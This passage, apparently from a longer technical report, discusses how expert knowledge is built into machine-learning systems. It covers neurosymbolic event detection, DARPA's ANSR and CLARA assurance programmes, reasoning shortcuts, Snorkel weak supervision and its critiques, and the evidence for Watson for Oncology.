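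DeepProbCEP is easier to instruct than Neuroplex, an earlier system from some of the same researchers. Neuroplex trains one neural network to imitate the expert's rules, then uses that network to train another. Developers must retrain both when a rule changes, and they can't be sure that the first network follows the rule in every situation. DeepProbCEP runs the rule directly, which is slower, but an expert can edit the rule and keep the trained network, provided that the network's "siren" label corresponds to actual sirens.

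### Why DARPA expects explicit knowledge to improve assurance

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, has based two programmes on the idea that systems like this could be easier to assure. The first, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), began seeking proposals in June 2022. In its announcement, DARPA (2022) argued that machine learning lacks transparency and robustness. It also argued that engineers can assure a system that reasons with explicit rules, but that such a system copes badly with unpredictable conditions. A hybrid would ideally have the strengths of both.

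DARPA's *ANSR* page argues that engineers have become better at finding defects in learned systems but can repair them only by retraining, which may not remove them. A monitor can switch the system to a safe fallback, but a military mission fails if that happens too often. DARPA suspects that many of these defects arise because learning systems cannot take in background knowledge. A system that could should handle new situations better, and its reasoning should provide evidence for an assurance case.

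ANSR calls a system trustworthy if it is robust to natural and hostile disturbances, if an assurance framework supports it with several kinds of evidence, and if its behaviour is predictable against a specification. A logical proof alone would not meet this broad standard. DARPA (2023) assigned SRI International, Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Collins Aerospace to develop the assurance framework, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to test what the other teams built. According to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*, the planned demonstration was an unaided reconnaissance mission over a dense urban area. DARPA's page still presents the programme's central claims as hypotheses, and no programme-wide results appear to be public.

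The second programme, CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), goes further and aims to make reasoning part of the learning component, in training as well as in use. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, programme manager Grosof (2026) cites DeepProbLog as an example of how to do this. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) page criticises the usual practice of attaching a reasoning component to a large language model, because the combination still has weak assurance.

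CLARA defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability. Verifiability means that software can check an output by proving it. Strong explainability includes "fine grained editability", so a person who finds the faulty line in a proof should be able to correct it. Davis's expert did much the same with MYCIN. The ideal user is a specialist in the subject who knows neither logic nor machine learning.

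Every CLARA team must produce fully verifiable outputs with an error rate no higher than the best existing system's. Each step of an explanation may expand into at most ten parts. Their systems must also be better than conventionally built ones at making correct decisions, including on unusual cases. In the second phase, the systems must need less training data for a new task than the best existing ones.

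DARPA calls that last measure sample complexity. It counts training data, so it would not include the hours an expert spends writing rules. A team could meet the target by moving work from the people who collect examples to the people who write rules. That may still be worthwhile when examples of an event are almost impossible to get, but a fair account of the saving would include the expert's time, as the account of PUFF did.

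Grosof's main evidence is a 2015 pilot he worked on, which applied rules to compliance with a US banking regulation. By his estimate, it was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, essentially manual process and had about 100 times fewer false alarms. Compliance suits this approach because lawyers have already written the rules, and a bank's records usually list who lent what to whom. A system that works from cameras or microphones has to infer the facts from images or sound before it can apply rules to them.

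In an amendment to the call for proposals, DARPA (2026) set 16 June 2026 as the target date for awards and 22 June as the expected start. No awards or results appear to be public yet. The first phase is scheduled to last 15 months and the second nine, so even if the teams started on time, results on training data are unlikely before late 2027.

### An early test of the assurance claim

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, have already compared hybrids with purely neural systems on several measures of assurance in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. The measures included resistance to corrupted inputs and to deliberate attacks, and whether the systems' stated confidence matched their accuracy. For the hybrids, they used Scallop, which resembles DeepProbLog but saves time by considering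 only the most likely ways of satisfying a rule. They gave both kinds of system the same underlying network and tested them on images and speech.

The hybrids did better only on tasks where the developers could state the exact operation, such as addition, and where the input was large enough that the neural system had difficulty learning the operation. They did not generally achieve higher assurance with less data, except on tasks with a known operation and some very rare answers.

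One of the tasks, adding up five handwritten digits, shows how rules can help with rare answers. If all digits are equally common, a total of 45, which requires five nines, turns up once in 100,000 examples. A purely neural system may never have an example to learn from. A hybrid can learn what a nine looks like from more common totals and leave the addition to the program. DeepProbCEP relies on the same effect, since gunshots are far more common than shootings. This is good evidence for using rules to detect rare events, as long as the rule is as reliable as addition.

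Richards and colleagues also rated the hybrids as more interpretable, but they defined any system with a readable intermediate step that way and did not test whether people understood the hybrids better. CLARA's teams may not test this either. DARPA (2026) told bidders that only the independent evaluators might need to plan for the ethical review required for studies with human participants.

### What a proof establishes

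A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose the rule is that two gunshots within five seconds mean a shooting, and the network classifies two sounds within that time as gunshots. DeepProbLog can then prove that there is a shooting, and anyone can check the proof. The proof would be just as valid if the sounds were fireworks, or if the microphone were next to a shooting range, where the rule is false.

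Probabilities do not solve this. If the network gives each of two clips a 95 per cent probability of being a gunshot, the rule gives the pair about 90 per cent. If clips with that score are gunshots only 70 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the correct figure is 49 per cent, even though the rule's arithmetic is right. One CLARA bidder pointed out to DARPA that guarantees about probabilities depend on well-calibrated learned components. DARPA replied that the programme focused on providing inferences with information about their uncertainty, such as upper and lower bounds. Such bounds are useful if they are right, and that has to be shown with data.

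Proof is valuable to an assessor because, as with a simple stop-arm check, they can turn their attention from the logic to the premises. In a driving system, the logic can guarantee that the car never decides to stop and move forward at the same time, whatever the cameras show. One of Grosof's examples is a rule against attacking a target that is too close to a school bus. A proof could show that an attack complied with the rule as the system understood the scene, but not that the detector was right about whether a school bus was nearby.

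The detector's outputs may not represent the things they are named after, which is a more basic problem than error. DARPA said, in answer to a bidder's question, that CLARA's teams "could" address the link between a network's outputs and the symbols in the rules, but none of the programme's listed measures tests that link directly.

### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues made this problem precise in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). Their main example is a car that has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A neural network detects which of these are in an image, and the rule determines whether the car should stop. During training, the developers tell the system only whether stopping was correct.

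The network can learn to report a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. The car then stops every time it should, so testing whether it stops will not reveal the error. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, a solution in which a model gives the right answers using concepts that do not have their intended meaning.

Suppose somebody adapts the system for an ambulance and tells it that it may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The instruction is correct, and the system follows it exactly.

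| In the road | What the network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency | What the ambulance should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Goes | Goes | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stops | Goes | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops | Goes | Stop |
| Pedestrian and red light | Red light | Stops | Goes | Stop |

The ambulance drives at pedestrians because of a fault that was already present in the ordinary car but harmless there. Although the network is unchanged and the new rule is right, the old test results don't cover the ambulance, because they tested the network only in combination with the old rule. This is awkward for a tellable system, because telling it a new rule can expose a hidden fault.

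The shortcut also makes the car's explanations wrong. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would be that the light was red, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues note in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025). An engineer could also formally verify that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would be worthless if the network never set "pedestrian" to true.

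A short calculation shows how much freedom the training data leave. Let g be the true state of the road, α(g) the state that the network reports, and β the rule that turns a state into an action. The network makes no mistakes in training if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every state g in the data. The ordinary car has four possible states, and three of them require it to stop. The network can report any of those three as any other, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of reporting that fit all the data perfectly. Only one of them is correct. More recordings of the same four states will not reduce the number.

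*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) proves that shortcuts affect DeepProbLog, and argues that they can arise in any design whose rules let the wrong concepts lead to the right answer.

DeepProbCEP largely avoided the problem in its 2021 experiments because the researchers gave each of the ten sounds its own complex event, so the label for a siren event showed that the latest clip was a siren. Many realistic rules give less information about individual sounds. For example, the 2021 paper describes a riot as a combination of shouting, breaking glass and sirens. If all three must occur, in any order, a network that swaps the names of breaking glass and sirens will detect riots just as well. But if an expert later added a rule that a siren means the police have arrived and the incident is over, a system using that network would close the incident when a window broke.

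### Remedies and their measured effect

One remedy is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. If the developers of the car also train it on ambulance journeys, only four of the 27 ways of reporting fit both tasks. All four report pedestrians correctly, which removes the dangerous error, and they differ only in whether they notice a red light when a pedestrian is also present. Marconato and colleagues measured a similar effect with handwritten digits, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections. When DeepProbLog learned only to add the digits, it scored 0 at recognising them. It scored 37.6 when it learned only to multiply them, and 99.8 when it learned both.

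Developers can also restrict the network so that each reported concept depends only on the matching feature of the world. In the car example, if the pedestrian detector cannot respond to traffic lights and the light detector cannot respond to pedestrians, only the correct solution remains. Marconato and colleagues tested this on two small problems whose training data covered every combination of concepts. None of the well-trained models had learned a shortcut with the restriction, compared with 83 to 100 per cent without it, depending on the problem and the method.

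That result depends on complete data. Suppose that in all the car's training pictures, pedestrians cross only when the car's traffic light is red. Then the car will stop every time even if the pedestrian detector reports nothing. One digit task used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd digits. Even with the restriction in place, DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums but 0.1 on the digits. It could swap even digits for odd ones and still get the right sum, for example by reading 4 and 8 as 5 and 7, which also add up to 12.

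The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the incomplete digit task, labelling alone did not help DeepProbLog. Adding a penalty that encouraged the network to use all ten digits raised the score for recognising them to 88.0. Also requiring the network to reconstruct the picture raised it to 96.2. With another method, the score was only 47.2 when all three remedies were used. Marconato and colleagues conclude that there is no general recipe.

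They also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Adding concept labels raised its concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. Even a network trained only on concept labels scored just 60.3 on the concepts, so shortcuts were probably not the main cause of the remaining errors. Poor annotations caused some of them, particularly for left turns. The version with the highest action score, 72.1, scored only 48.1 on the concepts, so a developer who chose by action score alone would have picked a version with much worse concepts than the best available.

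Experts can help by adding knowledge. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a method that lists every shortcut, meaning every false assignment of names that satisfies the rules, and then adds constraints until none is left. This could turn a vague request for more knowledge into a specific question for the expert, such as whether anything other than its role in a riot distinguishes a siren from breaking glass. But each added constraint must also be true, so someone who knows the subject has to check it.

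In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato and colleagues still describe finding an effective remedy that doesn't require substantial labelling as an open problem. For DeepProbCEP, this means labelling some individual sounds, which the method was designed to avoid. This may be manageable because, although shootings are rare, labelled recordings of gunshots and sirens are easy to find. A few clips of each would be enough to check whether the network had swapped their names.

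The shortcuts are also a security problem. In the Pacific Northwest tests, hybrids that used shortcuts were easier to attack, even when they were as accurate as the others. Richards and colleagues could find the shortcuts by inspecting the intermediate concepts, which a purely neural system does not provide. This supports DARPA's view of explainability, as long as someone inspects those concepts.

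An assessor can do so by testing each concept separately. If the network recognised 59 gunshots in a row, the assessor could claim, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of gunshots. If the 2020 network recognised gunshots as often as it recognised sounds in general, about 60 per cent of the time, it would have an 8 per cent chance of recognising all of the first five.

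## Labelling data with rules that experts write: Snorkel

DeepProbCEP treats the expert's rule as true, but much expert knowledge consists of rules of thumb that are only usually right. A pharmacologist who searches medical papers for side effects might look for the word "causes" between the name of a drug and the name of a disease, knowing that this will miss many cases and sometimes pick out false ones. *Weak supervision* can use such rules. It trains a model on labels that are easy to get but may be wrong, drawn from rules, databases or crowds of untrained workers, instead of labels that experts have assigned one at a time.

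Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built the best-known system of this kind, Snorkel, at Stanford University. Its users write labelling functions, which are short programs that take one example and either return a label or abstain. For example, a labelling function for side effects returns "true" if "causes" appears between a chemical and a disease with the chemical first, and "false" if the disease comes first. If the word doesn't appear between them, the function abstains.

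Snorkel runs all the rules over a large unlabelled collection, estimates how reliable each rule is, and combines their votes into a probability for each example. A classifier, usually a neural network, then trains on these probabilities. If an example has an 80 per cent probability of "yes", its training error is 80 per cent of the error for "yes" plus 20 per cent of the error for "no". The finished product contains the classifier but not the rules.

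### Weighing rules without knowing the answers

Snorkel estimates a rule's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Suppose that three rules always vote, make their mistakes independently, and have accuracies a1, a2 and a3 whichever answer is correct. Two rules agree when both are right or both are wrong, so rules i and j agree on this fraction of examples:

a_i × a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j)

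If the accuracies are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best rule agrees with each of the others on 58 per cent of examples, and the two weaker rules agree with each other on 52 per cent. To work backwards, double each agreement rate and subtract 1, which gives c12 = 0.16, c13 = 0.16 and c23 = 0.04. Each of these equals (2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1), so

(2a1 − 1)² = c12 × c13 / c23 = 0.64

and a1 is 0.9. Snorkel fits a larger statistical model that also allows for abstentions, but it relies on the same kind of information.

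Accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 also solve the equation, because rules with those accuracies would agree exactly as often. The method therefore has to assume that the rules are generally better than guessing. If several experts share a misconception, their rules will agree as often as if the experts were right. The estimate also needs plenty of data. With 1,000 examples, an agreement rate typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points by chance, which is nearly as much as the 2-point difference between the weaker rules' agreement rate and that of coin tosses.

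Now suppose that the rules vote yes, no and no on a new example, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. Each vote gets a weight equal to the logarithm of the rule's odds of being right, ln(a/(1 − a)). Yes votes count as positive and no votes as negative:

ln(0.9/0.1) − 2 ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 9 − 2 ln 1.5 = ln 4

The odds are therefore four to one, an 80 per cent chance of yes, although the majority said no.

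This calculation fails badly if the rules are not independent. Suppose an expert writes a rule with an accuracy of 0.9 and two colleagues write the same rule in slightly different words. When all three vote yes, the formula gives odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to one, and a probability of 99.9 per cent. But the three are really one rule, so one in ten of these labels is wrong, and the classifier trains on them as if they were almost certain.

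Duplicate rules also distort the estimates of accuracy. Ratner and colleagues describe ten rules, of which five are identical and right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99 per cent of the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the five copies are perfect and the five good rules are no better than chance. Snorkel therefore looks for pairs of rules whose votes are correlated and accounts for the correlation.

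*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) gives a range for each combined probability. Suppose all we know about the three matching votes is that each rule is right 90 per cent of the time whichever answer is correct. The true probability could then be anywhere from 87.5 to 100 per cent, so a single figure can suggest more certainty than we have.

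### The original trials

*Data Programming* (2016), which introduced the method, offered only anecdotal evidence that domain experts might find it easier than labelling. Ratner and colleagues tested this at a two-day workshop for biomedical researchers. After instruction, the participants had two and a half hours to write rules that find married couples in news articles. For comparison, the team trained models on about 2,500 labels, the number that crowd workers could produce in seven hours at ten seconds each.

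Models trained with the participants' rules had an average F1 score of 30.4, against 20.9 for models trained on hand-labelled data. Eight of the 14 participants who wrote rules matched or beat the hand-labelled models. But scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, and the developers' own 11 rules reached 54.2 on the same task, so the result depends heavily on who writes the rules. All the participants could program in Python, and the task, spotting marriages in news stories, needs no biomedical expertise. The study therefore shows that programmers can learn the method in a day, but not that the method captures specialist knowledge.

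Ratner and colleagues also compared Snorkel with models trained on full sets of hand labels. The last column shows how many hand-labelled examples the developers had while building each system.

| Task | Measure | Snorkel | Hand labels | Labelled examples used in development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that cause diseases | F1 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 888 |
| Married couples in the news | F1 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 2,796 |
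| Abnormal chest X-rays | AUC | 72.0 | 76.2 | 385 |
| Opinions in tweets about weather | Accuracy | 65.6 | 68.8 | 63 |

AUC is the percentage chance that the classifier scores a random abnormal X-ray higher than a random normal one. In a separate task for the US Food and Drug Administration, Snorkel extracted chemical reactions from scientific papers. Its F1 score was 54.1, compared with 17.6 when using labels taken directly from an existing database. Of the reactions it reported, 87 per cent were correct, but it found only 39 per cent of the reactions in the test set.

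Many experts cannot write Python, and those who can may not have the time. In *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2021), one data scientist says that the experts on a project were available for about an hour a week. Park and colleagues built Ziva, a tool in which experts explain labels by highlighting words, editing the text or sorting it into concepts. They tried it with ordinary people acting as experts on restaurant reviews, then wrote rules from the explanations of ten reviews.

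On 2,000 other reviews, the rules made from highlighted words were right 97 per cent of the time when they labelled a review negative, but they found only 3 per cent of the negative reviews. The best of the other methods found 11 per cent. Ten explanations are too few to cover the ways people complain, even when each explanation is sound.

### The objection about clean labels

Most of the systems in the table were developed with the help of hundreds of hand-labelled examples. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Weaker Than You Think* whether developers would do better to train on such examples directly. They took eight collections of English text with existing labelling rules and tested five methods for training a language model on the labels those rules produced. The methods are supposed to need only these weak labels, but their developers had also used clean ones, mostly as validation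 data for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training.

Zhu and colleagues found that all the weak-supervision methods did noticeably better than the rules' own labels when they had clean validation labels, but none did without them. A language model trained on those validation labels, however, beat every weak-supervision method in almost every case.

The validation sets were large, so the researchers repeated the comparison with fewer clean labels. With fewer than five per class, COSINE, one of the strongest weak-supervision methods, still performed better. With ten per class, a light form of training on the clean labels outperformed it on three of the four text-classification tasks. For classifying relations, such as cause and effect, 10 to 20 per class were often enough. Finding names in text took 50 labelled sentences in one collection and 400 in another.

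Training on the rules' labels first and the clean labels afterwards is a fairer way to use both sources. This helped when clean labels were very scarce, but with 50 per class (or 500 sentences for finding names) it gained less than 1 per cent over clean labels alone on six of the eight tasks. The clean examples were most useful when many of them contradicted the rules. Performance fell substantially when more than 70 per cent of them agreed with the rules, presumably because an example that confirms a rule gives the model little new information.

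Zhu and colleagues did not test Snorkel's method of weighing votes, and they acknowledge that their results may not apply to languages without strong pre-trained models. Their objection still applies to Snorkel, because its marriage task used 2,796 labelled development examples. Labelling each example once would take nearly eight hours at the ten seconds per label that Ratner and colleagues assumed, and three workers labelled each one.

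### The reply, and what it leaves open

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, repeated the comparison on the older tasks and confirmed the result. On four of the six tasks, fewer than 200 clean labels were enough to match a model that had used both rules and clean labels. They argue that those tasks were too easy and the rules often poor, so they assembled harder tasks with more categories or specialist content. On two of these, sorting bank customers' questions and sorting product reviews, even 1,000 clean labels alone were not enough to match a model that also used rules.

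Part of the difference comes from how the two teams count. The banking task has 77 categories, so 1,000 labels are only 13 per category, and Zhu and colleagues also found rules competitive in that range. Two specialist tasks provide better evidence. One classifies how chemicals affect proteins, using rules that the team improved with advice from a neuroscience student. The other finds unfair terms in online contracts, using rules written by a law student on the team. The table shows accuracy for the chemical task and F1 for the contracts, in per cent.

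| Task | Clean labels | Rules, then clean labels | Clean labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and proteins | 100 | 62.5 | 50.4 |
| | 401 | 72.6 | 68.4 |
| | 1,607 | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| Unfair contract terms | 50 | 34.5 | 16.5 |
| | 200 | 58.2 | 34.7 |

On the chemical task, the rules helped a great deal with 100 labels and hardly at all with 1,607. Over 90 per cent of the contract sentences belong to a single class, so a random sample of 200 contains few unfair terms of any one kind. An expert's rules should help most when examples are this sparse, and they did here.

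Zhang and colleagues also reused rules written for English requests to a voice assistant. They machine-translated Chinese and Japanese requests into English and applied the old rules. Training on clean labels alone took more than 1,000 labels in each language to match the results of training with the rules. Hand labels would not transfer to new text in this way. If the definition of a category changes, an expert may be able to edit a few rules and rerun them, whereas a hand-labelled collection would need relabelling.

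Neither team measured how many hours the experts spent. Zhu and colleagues point out that writing rules takes both subject knowledge and programming skill, and that labelling some examples may be quicker and cheaper. The 2017 workshop did compare working time, but the comparison was with crowd workers and on an easy subject.

Later results also give limited support to Snorkel's weighting. A simple majority vote matched or beat it in 14 of 15 comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, often by a small margin. Weights can change the result only when rules disagree, and most examples in Snorkel's own tasks had only one or two votes.

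### Rules written by language models

Language models can now write the rules, which removes the programming and much of the expert's work. The ALCHEMIST system prompts a model to write labelling programs rather than label each example, because a program can be rerun at little cost. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ALCHEMIST and a similar system, DataSculpt, with a small neural network trained directly on a few labelled examples. ALCHEMIST produced a better final classifier than direct training on four of the 11 text collections, and DataSculpt did so on one.

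The rules tended to be shallow. For restaurant reviews, ALCHEMIST's program looked for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "rude staff". No rule in either system covered a complaint about a business that had closed to the public while its storefront still advertised opening hours. DataSculpt also scored zero on some of the rarest relations between chemicals and proteins.

Lam and colleagues' system, EXPONA, combines rules written by a language model with small classifiers trained on the labelled examples, and discards any that perform poorly on those examples. It beat direct training on ten of the eleven collections and tied on the other, with an average gain of about four points. However, their version of direct training was weak. It had an F1 score of 35.5 on the chemical task with 241 labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues reached 58.5 per cent accuracy with 200 labels by training a pre-trained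 language model. The measures differ, but the gap is wide enough that EXPONA's advantage does not rebut Zhu and colleagues' objection.

Duplicate rules are still a problem when a machine writes the rules. On requests to a voice assistant, increasing EXPONA's rules from 20 to 40 of each type lowered the quality of the labels. Lam and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, noise and "spurious consensus". FlyingSquid, which combines votes on the assumption that they are independent, gave a final score of 49.0, against 61.8 for a simple majority vote.

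### What an auditor can check

A labelling rule is usually short enough for an auditor to read. The auditor can ask its author to justify it, run it over the data and trace a wrong training label to the rules that voted for it. With a modest hand-labelled sample, the auditor can also measure how often the rules are right. Zhang and colleagues found from such a check that the original rules for the chemical task, taken together, were right on only 55 per cent of the examples they labelled. Their revision raised this to 63 per cent.

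These advantages shrink when a language model writes the rules. DataSculpt produced 6,241 rules for one collection of medical papers, more than anyone is likely to read carefully, and there is no expert author to ask about them.

Checking the rules does not test the classifier, even if the rules are perfect. Ratner and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a patient whose muscle disease, myasthenia gravis, appeared as weakness after a dose of magnesium. None of their 33 rules labelled the sentence, but the neural network correctly identified a link between the chemical and the disease. Weak supervision is useful largely because the classifier can label examples that the rules don't cover, but an auditor cannot find the reason for those labels by reading the rules.

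The gap is wider for the chest X-rays, where the rules work on radiologists' written reports but the classifier gets only the images. An auditor could confirm that every rule interprets the reports correctly and still not know which features of the images the classifier uses. It might have learned to recognise the portable machine that a hospital uses for its sickest patients.

The auditor therefore has to test the classifier itself, using labels that don't come from the rules. If a rule labels "no sign of pneumonia" as pneumonia, a classifier that has learned the same mistake will be marked correct when it is tested against the rule's labels. Similarly, when Zhu and colleagues used labels from rules to choose settings for their models, the chosen settings worked no better than random ones.

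Testing therefore needs its own clean labels, and weak supervision leaves more of them for testing, an advantage that doesn't show up in a comparison of training methods. A team that can get only a few hundred expert labels could use rules for most of the training, use a few dozen labels to choose settings, and keep the rest for the hundreds of tests needed to support a strong claim about reliability. Those tests should use real examples from the intended setting, because cases invented by doctors, like rules, reflect what their authors expect to see.

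## Training a cancer adviser on cases written by doctors: Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was a commercial program that recommended cancer treatments. Doctors invented the patients it was trained on and supplied the right answers, whereas Snorkel's users write rules to label real documents. IBM agreed in 2012 to develop Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital in New York, and began selling it in Asia a few years later. By 2018, according to an IBM spokesperson quoted by DOTmed, 230 hospitals were using it and it had "supported care for more than 84,000 patients."

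Hospital staff entered a patient's details, and the program sorted the possible treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (orange) and "not recommended" (red). It also showed medical articles that supported its advice.

### Why the doctors invented patients

The original plan was to use real records, and The ASCO Post's *IBM's Watson Goes Through Basic Training in Oncology* reported in 2013 that the hospital was teaching the system from its own anonymised case histories. IBM later decided that "synthetic" (invented) cases would work better. In STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), the hospital explained that standards of care change so fast that old records may show outdated treatments. It also said that a record shows only the treatment one patient received, while an invented case can list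 several good options.

These are sound reasons. Learning from patients' survival would have been harder still, because doctors tend to give the harshest treatments to patients fit enough to bear them, which makes those treatments look better than they are. It also requires data from many patients. Lynda Chin, who led a separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients was not a very big number for finding subgroups that respond differently.

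An invented case has the form of an ordinary training example but records an expert's opinion about a patient who never existed, so training on such cases is a form of knowledge injection. Reporters from STAT, a medical news outlet, watched one training session for their 2017 investigation, reprinted as Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Three oncologists met with five IBM engineers and discussed what to recommend when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. The radiation specialist said that without evidence, "you don't know if something should be in green". They still had to choose colours, and a green label doesn't show whether it is based on a large trial or on the judgement of three colleagues.

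IBM's internal slides, which STAT obtained, listed the number of training cases for eight cancers as of July 2017, from 635 for lung cancer to 106 for ovarian cancer. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type, and a complaint in the slides was that IBM had set the number of cases "without statistical input". *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that specialists scored the program's suggestions for over 550 breast cancer cases and that IBM fed the scores back into it.

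A few hundred cases can cover only a small share of the possible combinations of symptoms and test results. Ten yes/no facts about a patient can combine in 1,024 ways, and the breast cancer module used 270 attributes. Most combinations don't need their own case, but the doctors had to think of the ones that did.

### An unsafe recommendation

One slide described a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors shouldn't give it to patients with serious bleeding. According to the slides, customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

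Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that it believed the bevacizumab advice came from system testing and did not concern a real patient. In a 2019 interview with The ASCO Post, *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology*, IBM's Nathan Levitan said that the errors were isolated among tens of thousands of correct recommendations, and that IBM's quality process had caught them before they reached a patient. The documents don't mention any harm to patients, but nobody appears to have published a study that looked for it.

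According to the slides, the training was largely to blame. The cases probably taught Watson that bevacizumab suits many lung cancers, but too few of them showed when to withhold it. It is unlikely that any oncologist taught Watson to give the drug to a bleeding patient. An oncologist could have stated the exception in one sentence, and a check on the output could have enforced it for every patient. Writing cases is a poor way to convey a prohibition, because the system has to infer it from examples.

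### Agreement with doctors as evidence

IBM's main evidence for the product was *concordance*, the rate at which its advice matched that of doctors. In the best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) compared Watson's advice with that of a tumour board (specialists who decide on treatment together) at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. They counted a match whenever the board's choice was among Watson's green or orange options, and reported 93 per cent concordance on 638 breast cancers.

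Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, shows how much that figure depends on the method. The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, while Watson gave its advice in 2016. To allow for new treatments, the board reconsidered every case in which the two disagreed but none in which they agreed, so the review could only raise concordance. Concordance was 73 per cent before the review, which therefore removed about three quarters of the disagreements. Some of those changes may well reflect medical progress, but we can't tell from the study how many agreements would also have disappeared if the board had reconsidered them.

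Counting orange options as agreement also raises concordance, especially if the list is long. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from India, China and South Korea and found a large gap between concordance with and without the orange options. The table gives concordance in per cent.

| Comparison | Green only | Green or orange |
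|---|---|---|
| India, before the second look (Coiera) | 46 | 73 |
| US breast cancer specialists (McNamara and colleagues) | 78.5 | 87.9 |
| Pooled studies (Zhou and colleagues) | 52.7 | 81.5 |

The pooled figure of 81.5 per cent is a poor guide to results worldwide, because 1,000 of the 1,807 patients came from two Indian studies led by Somashekhar.

Even a fair count would not show that the advice was good. IBM told STAT that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the product before its release. Since their hospital had also trained it, their approval could show that it had learned their preferences, but not that those preferences were right. Doctors at other hospitals are better judges, but they read many of the same trials and can make the same mistakes.

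Suppose that each patient has two possible treatments, one of which is better, and that a tumour board picks the better one 80 per cent of the time. A program that copies the board agrees with it every time and is right 80 per cent of the time. A superior program that is right 90 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the board's, agrees with it in only

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

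or 74 per cent of cases. Judged by concordance, the better program looks much worse.

Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that Andrew Norden, IBM's deputy chief health officer, said an earlier 90 per cent result from India validated the system as useful. But one of his internal presentations in 2017 described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely."

### Two better tests

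In *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) paired Watson's green option with the treatment that the patient's doctor had chosen at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. Of 313 pairs, 166 were identical. A panel of the hospital's oncologists judged only the other 147, without knowing which option was Watson's. It found Watson's option unacceptable 75 times and the doctor's 47 times.

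If every choice that Watson and the doctors agreed on was acceptable, Watson's failure rate was 24 per cent and the doctors' was 15 per cent. But the panel would have missed any mistake they both made. "Acceptable" also meant consistent with the hospital's own practice, which favoured its doctors. The study, which IBM paid for, favoured Watson in another way, by leaving out cases where Watson's treatment was unavailable in Thailand.

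McNamara and colleagues tested whether Watson changed doctors' minds. At a cancer centre in New Jersey, they showed breast cancer cases to specialists and to oncologists who normally treated other cancers. The doctors saw the cases first without Watson's advice, then with it and with data on how doctors had treated similar patients. The specialists' choices hardly changed. The other oncologists chose green or orange options 75.5 per cent of the time at first and 95.3 per cent the second time.

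McNamara and colleagues call this an improvement, but they measured it by Watson's own colour ratings, so a doctor who followed a mistake by Watson would also count as improved. Non-specialists have the most to gain from Watson's advice but are the least able to notice when it is wrong. In seven of the 88 cases, at least two of the three specialists rejected Watson's options. In one of these, Watson recommended chemotherapy for a 77-year-old woman with a small early tumour, while two specialists chose hormone treatment alone.

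### One hospital's preferences in other countries

One of the New Jersey specialists, who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, chose Watson's green option in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 75 per cent for her colleagues. That difference could be due to chance, but Memorial Sloan Kettering did not deny its influence on Watson. "So it's a very unapologetic bias," Andrew Seidman, one of the hospital's lead trainers, told STAT. He argued that long experience was the next best thing to randomised trials.

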